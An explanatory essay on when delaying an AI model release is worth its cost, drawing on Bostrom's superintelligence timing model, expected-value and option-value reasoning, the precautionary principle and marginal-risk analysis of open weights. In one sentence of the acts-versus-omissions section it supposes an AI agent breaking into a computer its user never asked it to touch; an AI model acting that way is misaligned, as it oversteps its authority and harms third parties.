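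In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, which greatly changes the answer to what is lost by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

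He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

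Developers could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's model, each year of waiting costs the average person a 1-in-40 chance of dying before the launch. When the risk of catastrophe is around 20%, waiting another year is therefore worthwhile only if research reduces that risk by about two percentage points. The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

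where *p* is the initial risk of catastrophe, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). For a risk that starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best wait is eight months. If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table shows some of Bostrom's other results.

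| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety research tends to shorten the best wait because waiting achieves little, and very fast research shortens it because the work is soon finished. The best wait also depends on a person's values. With an initial risk of 50% that shrinks by 1% a year, the best wait in the table is zero. It rises to 29 years for someone who discounts future years of life at 3% a year, but returns to zero if that person also expects life after superintelligence to be twice as good.

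In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is often to build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, with the length of the pause depending on what tests reveal. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can test it directly. This supports holding back a finished system far more than it supports stopping research.

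He also warns that if a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may ignore later warnings, and that a ban might push development towards less scrupulous groups. He considers a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, partly because it ends on its own when a competitor catches up.

Many people will reject the premise that only those now alive count. In an online discussion of his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue this premise was the correct stance. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads both Bostrom's paper and a recent one by Amodei as arguments for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. People alive today also have conflicting interests. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, but everyone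 would face the same gamble.

These numbers can't be applied to an ordinary product launch. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, and releasing it sooner would not have cured ageing. Bostrom expects even AI just short of superintelligence to reduce death rates slowly, because new treatments have to pass trials and then reach patients around the world. Medical researchers might also get trusted access to a model before its public release.

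### What developers learn from a release

Delay can also postpone improvements in safety. In a 2023 post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued for releasing successively more powerful systems so that developers and society can learn from each before the next arrives. It later gave a similar reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases. On this view, a company may learn less about a model's dangers by keeping it in the laboratory for another six months than by letting a limited group use it for a few weeks.

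Fable 5 is some evidence for this argument, since Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in response to the report by Amazon's researchers. But Amazon's cloud business was already one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, so Anthropic might have learned the same thing without a public launch.

Learning from use works best when the developer can see what goes wrong and fix it, which is easier with a hosted model than with open weights. The first mistakes must also be small enough to recover from, and the people they hurt may not be the ones who benefit from what the developer learns. OpenAI's reasoning therefore supports releasing models in small steps more clearly than releasing them quickly, because a release in steps still makes everyone outside the first group wait.

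### What users have gained so far

Programmers provide some of the best evidence on the benefits of current models, because they leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

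The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the programmer, and agents that carry out tasks alone. Together they raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes to a program) by about 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions of a program) by only 30%. The agents that work alongside a programmer increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

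Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still have to do in reviewing code and deciding what to release. Writing code faster therefore moves the bottleneck to a later stage. They found another bottleneck among consumers. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase across four large app marketplaces. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

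These figures could be too high or too low. Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To check for this, the researchers looked at Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found that commits rose by 23% after people adopted it. That is too little to explain the 109% rise for agents that work alongside a programmer, but it is close to the effect on releases. The figures could also be too low because the study covers public projects and consumer apps, so it misses most of the software that companies write for their own use.

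The loss from holding a model back depends on what it adds to the previous one. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, within three weeks of its launch in early 2025. The increase in their commits levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then grew sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November. Those developers would probably have lost something if Anthropic had held Opus 4.5 back, although their output of useful software may not have risen as much as their commits.

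Other studies of programmers found smaller gains, or even losses. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports an estimate that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Only experienced programmers benefited, even though beginners used AI for more of their code. In a 2025 randomised trial that Demirer and colleagues cite, AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive. Both results come from older tools that were far worse at programming than today's models.

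The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson made a broader estimate by asking Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month. They calculated in 2025 that Americans had gained about $97 billion from it in 2024, beyond what they paid. This is the value of having AI at all. If a new model increased it by a tenth, delaying that model by nine weeks would cost Americans about $1.7 billion, or roughly $5 each. Nine weeks is how long the public waited for most of the abilities of Mythos Preview.

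This is an average, and losses vary widely between users. Most people would hardly notice a loss of $5, but a few might miss a correct diagnosis or be hacked through a software flaw that the new model would have found. A developer could reduce such losses by giving early access to the people with the most urgent uses.

### Does slow adoption make a short delay cheap?

A delay of a few weeks probably matters for software, where many customers already use an older model and can switch to its successor within days. The growth in commits after Opus 4.5 fits that pattern. Supporters of delay can reply that people take years to adopt a new technology, so a few weeks at the start make little difference. This is more plausible for hospitals, which have to test a system, train staff and change procedures before patients benefit.

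Delaying a model can do as much harm when adoption is slow as when it is immediate. Suppose a medical model would eventually save 1,000 lives a year, but hospitals adopt it at a steady rate over ten years. If releasing it a month late makes every hospital adopt it a month later, the delay eventually leads to about 83 more deaths, as many as if all the hospitals had been ready on the first day. Most of those deaths would come years afterwards, when nobody would connect them with the delay. If the hospitals instead used the month to prepare, and caught up with the original schedule as soon as the model came out, the delay would lead to less than one additional death.

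How much is lost also depends on whether the delay pushes back later models. If the next model arrives on its original date, people lose only what the withheld model would have added until then. If every later model is delayed too, for example because the same engineers have to repair the safeguards before they can work on the successor, the losses continue after the withheld model is released.

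## When is waiting worth its cost?

Once a developer has roughly estimated what people lose with each month of delay, it has to compare that loss with the harm it hopes to prevent. The simplest method uses expected value, which is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $200 billion counts as a loss of $2 billion. By this rule, a developer should keep waiting as long as another month of safety work lowers expected harm by more than the benefit people lose in that month.

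In a hypothetical example, releasing a model would yield $0.4 billion of extra benefit a month. Releasing it today carries a 1% chance of a $200 billion harm, and each month of safety work halves that chance.

| Months of waiting | Chance of the harm | Expected harm | Benefit lost | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $2 billion | $0 | $2 billion |
| 1 | 0.5% | $1 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
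| 2 | 0.25% | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 3 | 0.125% | $0.25 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.45 billion |

The first month of waiting lowers expected harm by $1 billion and the second by $0.5 billion, so each is worth more than the $0.4 billion it costs. A third month would lower expected harm by only $0.25 billion, so the developer should release the model after two.

If the chance of harm instead starts at 0.1%, expected harm is $0.2 billion. A month of work would remove only half of that, so immediate release is best.

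The developer should not wait if the starting chance of disaster is below 0.4%. It should wait one month if the chance is between 0.4% and 0.8%, two months up to 1.6%, and three months up to 3.2%. Nobody can measure the chance of a rare disaster that precisely. At 0.4%, 500 similar releases would cause two disasters on average, and at 0.8% they would cause four. Luck could easily account for the difference, and no developer has 500 similar releases to learn from.

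A developer that is unsure of the risk can average over the possibilities. Suppose it is 90% confident that the risk is 0.1% but thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is 10%. The average is about 1.1%, so it should wait two months even though it thinks the model is probably safe enough to release today. Most of that average comes from the higher risk estimate, which is also the one people are most likely to dispute.

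Another approach is to minimise regret, meaning the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses this method to choose among rules for AI companies under 13 different sets of assumptions. Suppose the risk in the example is either 0.1% or 1%. Releasing immediately could cost up to $0.7 billion more than the best choice, waiting two months up to $0.65 billion more, and waiting one month up to $0.3 billion more, so one month is the best compromise. If the developer also considers a possible risk of 10%, the best compromise becomes three months. With this method, the developer doesn't have to say how likely each possibility is, but still has to decide which ones to take seriously.

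### How much does a month of safety work achieve?

The example also assumes that safety work halves the risk every month. If it reduced the risk by only a tenth, the first month of work on a model with a 1% risk would lower expected harm by $0.2 billion and cost $0.4 billion, so the developer should release the model immediately. Slow safety work can be a reason to release sooner, as in Bostrom's calculations for superintelligence, or to look for another way to reduce the harm.

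*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who makes two promises about the development of very powerful AI. The monthly chance of losing control of it must stay below a ceiling of about 1%, and no advance may come more than a year late. Without protection, the risk from the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Gan assumes that this takes at least 17 months if a company devotes all its computing power to it. The company has 30 months, which is 18 months of development at full speed plus the permitted year of delay. But Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. If the research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises.

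Those inputs are judgements, not measurements, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Its example gives a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, and concerns a race to superhuman AI rather than the launch of one product. Still, a company that asks for three more months should be able to explain what the work will achieve in that time.

Waiting can increase risk. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a model in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause temporarily removes the second danger but not the first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that if safety knowledge doesn't improve in the meantime, delay only adds exposure to danger. Delaying an ordinary release could similarly increase risk if customers kept using an old model that was easier to misuse than its replacement.

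### The value of keeping a choice open

Waiting can also be worthwhile if the developer learns more about the model, even without making it any safer. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied this problem for wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, as did Claude Henry in work published the same year. People who leave a valley alone can still build a dam there later, but they can't restore the valley once they flood it. If they may learn more about the valley's value in the meantime, treating the decision as now or never makes building now look better than it is.

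Quasi-option value is an economic term that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is hard to undo, and there is something to learn by waiting.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, with an 80% chance of a $1 billion net benefit and a 20% chance of $3 billion in net harm. Publishing now has an expected value of $0.2 billion (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3), so it is better than never publishing. But if a month of study would reveal which case is true, the developer could publish only in the good case, for an expected value of $0.8 billion. The information is worth $0.6 billion, so the developer should wait if the month's delay costs less than that.

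If the month's delay costs $0.1 billion, waiting has an expected value of $0.7 billion. Suppose the developer could instead host the model, discover any problem through use, and withdraw it after only a tenth of the harm. Hosting it now would be worth $0.74 billion (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.3), slightly more than waiting. So the developer should study the model first if publication is the only option, but host it immediately if withdrawal would work that well.

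The same reasoning applies to business investment. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) argues that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the firm expects to gain by waiting for information. Delaying a release has no option value if no test is planned or if the test's result would not affect the decision.

Bostrom also models a developer that repeatedly tests a finished superintelligent system before launching it. The tests usually can't distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% risk, but they are better at separating terrible systems from those that are not obviously terrible. Even with such imprecise tests, the developer does better to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing than to fix a date in advance.

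Option value doesn't always favour delay, because waiting can have irreversible effects too. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be as hard to recover as the benefits it gives up. A more serious example is a patient who dies while a medical model is under review. The original result also doesn't cover every kind of decision, because Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered fairly simple choices, such as whether to develop a piece of land. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

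### How quickly should society adopt a risky technology?

Economists have since applied these ideas to AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-improving one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back.

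In one numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and leaves half the sectors that have adopted the technology unable to stop using it. The estimated chance that a disaster is still to come falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to 3% after 40. A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss, so the sectors with the least to lose adopt first. On the best path, adoption starts slowly, then accelerates, and takes about 40 years to reach every sector.

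In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly. If the new technology raises annual growth by 1.8 percentage points instead of 0.6, full adoption takes almost 60 years. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster progress makes being stuck with the technology more harmful. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

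This result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, although adoption should still be gradual. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that faster adoption can be best if regulation can prevent misuse. They assume that society learns as time passes, however few people use the technology.

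*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models adoption over two periods. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4. The first period then has an expected loss of 0.2 (1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2), but full use reveals whether the damage is real. If people can stop when it is, the second period has an expected gain of 0.7 (0.7 × 1), which brings the expected total to a gain of 0.5. In this example, a technology that looks harmful on average is worth adopting in order to learn about it.

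If people can't stop using the technology, the loss of 0.2 repeats and full adoption is a mistake. Some early use can still be worthwhile when the odds are slightly better. With a 26% chance of damage, the technology still looks harmful on average, but using it for about half of all purposes at first is better than not using it. With a 20% chance, it looks beneficial, but it is best to start with two-thirds adoption because people who can't go back should hold off on some uses until they know more.

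Gans compares four cases. The table shows how being able to learn affects how much AI society should adopt in the first period.

| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt more | Adopt less if AI looks beneficial on average; possibly adopt some if it looks harmful |
| In the laboratory | No change | Adopt less if AI looks beneficial on average; no change if it looks harmful |

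Whether to follow Gans or Acemoglu and Lensman therefore depends on the kind of harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, lists disinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real-world use. An AI tutor may do very well in a trial but still discourage students once all their classmates have one. But a developer can test whether a model writes working cyberattacks without releasing it to the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

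Gans also ties the amount people learn to how widely they use AI, which probably overstates the case for speed. A thousand users may reveal most of the faults that a hundred million would. If so, a developer can learn from a small release and avoid most of the exposure.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning through both use and time. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator, but it may also bear too little of the harm or keep too much of the gain. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator can do well by capping scale, raising the cap as reassuring evidence arrives and leaving it in place when the evidence is bad. The cap stops the company from going faster but lets it go slower, so society still benefits from any private reasons the company may have for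 caution.

Under such a cap, society does at least as well as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly, whatever the company knows. But this guarantee doesn't protect against a regulator that badly misjudges the danger, because the model assumes that the regulator and the company start with the same estimate of the danger. A staged release works in a similar way if the evidence from each step actually determines whether the next one goes ahead.

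All three papers are about whole technologies spreading over long periods. A developer can't use them to choose between waiting two weeks and waiting six, but they help it decide what to ask: whether a test would reveal the harm, whether it could reverse the release, and how much it could learn from a small group of users.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a fixed chance of human extinction each year it is used. People should stop using it when the value they place on a year of life, as a multiple of their yearly consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

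Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, a ratio of roughly 6. If the yearly risk from the AI is 1%, they should use it until the ratio reaches 10. If the risk is 2%, they should stop at 5, and because their ratio is already above that, they should never start. Jones says the two risk figures are "completely made up", but both are well within the range of expert disagreement.

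Whether waiting is worth its cost at 1% depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion. At a value of 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their well-being. At 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being has an upper limit.

| Relative risk aversion | Best length of use at a 1% yearly risk | Total risk of extinction | Highest one-off risk worth taking for 10% growth | Same, if AI also halves death rates |
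|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The last two columns come from a second model in which people face all the risk at once (with risk aversion of 1.01 in the first row). Longer lives make a large difference because they don't lose value as extra consumption does. Giving future generations more weight lowers the risk worth taking when AI brings only wealth, because there is more to lose, but raises it when AI also lengthens lives, because many more people would enjoy the longer lives.

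Jones leaves out the possibility of making the AI safer first, but acknowledges that it may be best to delay until further work can no longer lower the risk. Houlden's post *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends Jones's analysis and adds the option of a pause. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code for the pause results. The code had selected choices that were better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall. In the corrected results, pausing was best in some cases.

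Jones's figures are most useful for testing an argument. The claim that enormous wealth would justify a one-in-three chance of extinction depends on assuming that well-being keeps rising almost without limit as people get richer. Someone who rejects even a 5% risk has to explain why a large reduction in disease wouldn't change their mind. Most decisions to release a model don't involve a credible risk of extinction, and for those it is better to start with the benefits and harms in the simpler calculation.

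### The precautionary principle

All these methods need at least rough probabilities. The precautionary principle is meant for people who don't have them. Its weak form, which appears in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone objects to this. An AI developer that accepts it can't dismiss a danger just because nobody has proved it, but the principle gives no rule for how long to wait.

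The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to go ahead. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists wrote in 1998, calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established. It says the activity's proponents should bear the burden of proof. A 2023 open letter took a similar position on AI. It called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and for safety rules that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

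The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything. Releasing a model might help criminals attack a hospital, but withholding it might leave the hospital with a flaw that the model would have found, so the principle forbids both release and delay. Sunstein thinks people usually miss this contradiction because they notice some risks and overlook others. They readily imagine a new technology causing a disaster, and they feel losses more strongly than gains they never had. The drug lag is one of his examples.

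One reply is to reserve the strong form of the precautionary principle for catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about doing better than that outcome, and can't accept what might happen under the other options. The feared disaster must also be realistic, since otherwise people could block any action by imagining one. A model that might help someone start a pandemic could meet these conditions if delaying it means that most people wait a few months for a better chatbot, but it would not if the people waiting had a fatal disease that the model might help cure.

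The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein by requiring consistency. If a standard of evidence is low enough to rule out the release, people must apply the same standard to the delay. If it rules out both, they should raise it until it allows at least one. Vague stories about a cyberattack and a missed cure then cancel out, while a working attack that testers have seen the model produce still counts against release. Sunstein came to support special precautions against catastrophic risks, as long as people weigh the costs and dangers those precautions create.

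In these narrower versions, the principle is useful for a small class of decisions, mainly those involving an irreversible disaster whose probability nobody can estimate. It helps little with ordinary releases, where both releasing and waiting carry moderate risks. For new technologies that may bring extreme dangers or opportunities, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends rules that regulators revise as they learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo derive a similar approach from their model.

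### Is causing harm worse than withholding a benefit?

The calculations so far treat a death caused by a released model and a death caused by a delay as equally bad, but many people disagree. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who could not be moved. Foot held that the hospital must not make the gas, even though more people would live and nobody would intend the death. On this view, the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them.

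James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself, but his example doesn't show that the difference is irrelevant when a company with decent motives has to choose between two groups of strangers. In the example, two men each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man seems no better than the first, but both men want the boy dead, and the second could save him with almost no effort.

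In Foot's example, the fumes are certain to kill, whereas a release only creates a risk. A rule against creating any risk of injuring others would also ban driving, so it makes more sense to give extra weight to harm that a developer causes. In the worked example at the start of this section, counting the $200 billion harm double would have the same effect as doubling its probability, and the developer should then wait three months instead of two. A moderate moral preference for avoiding such harm therefore changes the answer less than the uncertainty about its probability does.

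The reasonable amount of extra weight depends on how directly the developer causes the harm. A criminal who misuses a model bears much of the blame, though the developer shares it if the misuse was foreseeable and easy to prevent. But if an AI agent breaks into a computer that its user never asked it to touch, no criminal shares the blame, and the harm looks more like that from the fumes in Foot's hospital.

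A developer that holds back its own unreleased model declines to offer people something new. In June 2026, by contrast, a US government order led Anthropic to cut off Claude Fable 5, which customers had already begun to rely on. A government that stops a willing company from serving willing customers interferes with them, and needs a stronger justification than a company that hasn't launched a product. Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that the distinction between acts and omissions has little force for governments, which always have to choose between policies.

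The people at risk from a release are often not the people who gain from it, which also affects what a developer will choose to do. Suppose the company in the worked example would earn $0.2 billion a month from its model and would have to pay for only a tenth of the harm. A month of safety work would reduce its own expected loss from $0.2 billion to $0.1 billion but cost it $0.2 billion, so it would release the model immediately, although society would do better to wait two months. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that, in their model, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly. They show that a tax equal to the expected damage a firm ignores would correct this. They also consider a temporary ban in sectors where misuse would do the most harm, until the technology has proved reasonably safe.

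Even if the total gain exceeds the total loss, the people who lose can fairly object unless someone compensates them, and nobody can compensate the dead. One reply is that everyone accepts some danger from other people's activities because they benefit from the freedom to act in similar ways. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also travel by car or buy goods that arrive by road. That argument is convincing when the benefits of AI are widespread, but much less so for a small hospital that can't afford the new model and has to defend itself against attackers who can.

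Concern for the worst-off can also favour speed. Jones notes that poor people would be more willing than rich people to gamble on much higher living standards. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the badly off shortens the best wait before launching superintelligence. The best wait becomes much longer if one thinks that life beyond about 70 adds little, because older people would then gain less from a successful launch, while the young could still lose the years they expect to have. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that old age seems less valuable now mainly because of the illness and isolation that often come with it.

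Giving defenders access to a model before its general release can reduce the conflict, because some of the people most exposed to attacks get protection in return for the risk. Early access helps them only if they have the staff to repair their systems in time, and it doesn't help people who face a different danger, such as a pandemic.

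## Whom does a delay actually delay?

Withholding a model mainly delays people who can't get a similar ability elsewhere. A government hacking unit may be able to steal the model's weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program and a teenager who wants to cause trouble probably can't do any of these things. Holding the model back for a year might therefore delay the volunteer and the teenager by the full year, but the hacking unit by only a few weeks. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what each of them would have done with the model.

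### Marginal risk and its critics

Marginal risk is the usual way to account for substitutes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies it to open-weight models, where it means the deliberate misuse a model adds beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already make possible. An analyst should first describe who would misuse the model and how, then establish how much of that harm already happens and what protects people from it. The analyst can then judge how much harm the model adds and how easily people could defend against it, and should state which of these judgements are uncertain.

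Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven earlier studies they examined had left out part of this analysis. They provisionally judged that open image models added considerable risk of fake sexual images, because people without technical skills could use adapted versions to depict a particular person, and such images had already harmed people. They provisionally judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws.

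That judgement about software flaws, made in 2024, rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview cast doubt on the second assumption. Whether defenders keep better access depends partly on whom developers give access to.

The method also can't settle a release decision by itself because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, it doesn't account for the benefits of release or what is lost by not releasing. Developers have also been slow to apply it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

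A more serious objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals across a country, and each new model raises that chance by a tenth. After ten releases the chance is 2.6%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and argues that companies or regulators need a stable limit on tolerable risk before they compare models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects most strongly to judging each open-weight release against the previous one, since nobody can withdraw the earlier model if the total risk turns out to be too high.

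How much risk a release adds depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently say which one they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies still have no shared baseline.

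Marginal risks can also add up to less than the total risk. Suppose three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 87.5%, and with only two developers it would be 75%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore 12.5 percentage points, and the three together total only 37.5 points. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that the concept lets developers justify unacceptable risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

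A comparison with today's models helps a developer work out whether holding back its own model would prevent any harm, while a comparison with 2023 helps society decide whether the total danger has become too great. If the total is too high but each model adds little, one company's delay won't solve the problem, and a limit on every developer or better defences would be needed.

### Who gains from a release, and how much

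Kapoor and colleagues ask what a release adds to the risk for society as a whole. Commey asks who gains the ability, and compares four policies: controlled access on the developer's own servers, a defender-first window that ends with publication of the weights, immediate publication with default safeguards, and immediate publication with hardly any safeguards.

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries have the money and skill to pursue a substitute. Opportunists would misuse the model only if it were easy to get. Defenders are the many separate maintainers and organisations that protect software.

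In the main example, sophisticated adversaries take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute (a rate of 0.95 a year), and defenders take 1.43 years (a rate of 0.70 a year). In the model, a group's chance of finding a substitute in the next week doesn't depend on how long it has been looking, so the probability that a group with rate λ still has none after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). Immediate release would give the ability to everyone who would otherwise lack it, so it would raise the group's chance of having the ability at that date by the same amount.

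| Group | Gain from release after one month | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunists with no substitute | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After a year, 61% of sophisticated adversaries would have found a substitute anyway, compared with 50% of defenders, so release improves defenders' chances more than those of sophisticated adversaries. It improves opportunists' chances most, because they would otherwise have had nothing. A developer's argument that criminals will get the capability anyway may therefore apply only to organised crime.

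The one-month column is also relevant to real delays, many of which have lasted only weeks. Almost nobody has found a substitute that soon after a model is ready, so withholding it delays adversaries and defenders nearly equally. The gap between them widens later. But if an adversary already has an adequate substitute on the first day, withholding the model takes nothing from that adversary, and the only security reasons left for withholding it are to stop opportunists and to avoid a release that can't be undone.

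The table treats the ability as equally useful to everyone. In the main example, Commey makes it slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10 against 0.95), and defenders still gain more after a year (0.47 against 0.43). Adversaries would gain more if the ability were over about 28% more useful to them than to defenders. Defenders could also be faster than adversaries. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries' chances after a year as to defenders'.

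### When does open release become better than control?

If adversaries have no way to find a substitute, controlled access keeps the ability from them for as long as it lasts. The faster they can find one, the less control achieves, and at some speed open release may become the better policy. In a simplified version of the model, where harm is proportional to what adversaries can do, the threshold is

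λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

where ρ is the yearly discount rate, which gives later harms and benefits less weight. To find θ, take the amount by which open release would be worse than control if adversaries had no substitutes, and divide it by the extra harm adversaries would do if they had the ability from the start.

Commey sets ρ at 0.35. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so open release is better if adversaries take less than 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, that limit falls to just under four months. At the main example's rate of 0.95 a year, open release is better than control as long as θ is below about 0.73.

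How quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes can't by itself determine whether control or open release is better, because some cases have no threshold. If opportunists would do enough damage, θ is above 1 and control is better however quickly those adversaries find substitutes. If the public benefits of openness are large enough, θ is below zero and open release is better even when adversaries have no substitute.

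### The chance of a successful head start

A defender-first window gives defenders a head start only if they finish protecting their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability as

*P* = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which the selected defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years.

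In the main example μ is 2.5, so defenders need just under five months on average. A nine-week window succeeds 33% of the time, a six-month window 60% and a one-year window 70%. Even an unlimited window would succeed only 72% of the time, because some adversaries find a substitute first. If defenders worked twice as fast, a six-month window would succeed 80% of the time. Once a window lasts several months, speeding up defenders therefore helps more than extending the window.

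A long window may achieve almost nothing if defenders are slow and adversaries are fast. For example, if defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time.

### How the best policy depends on the assumptions

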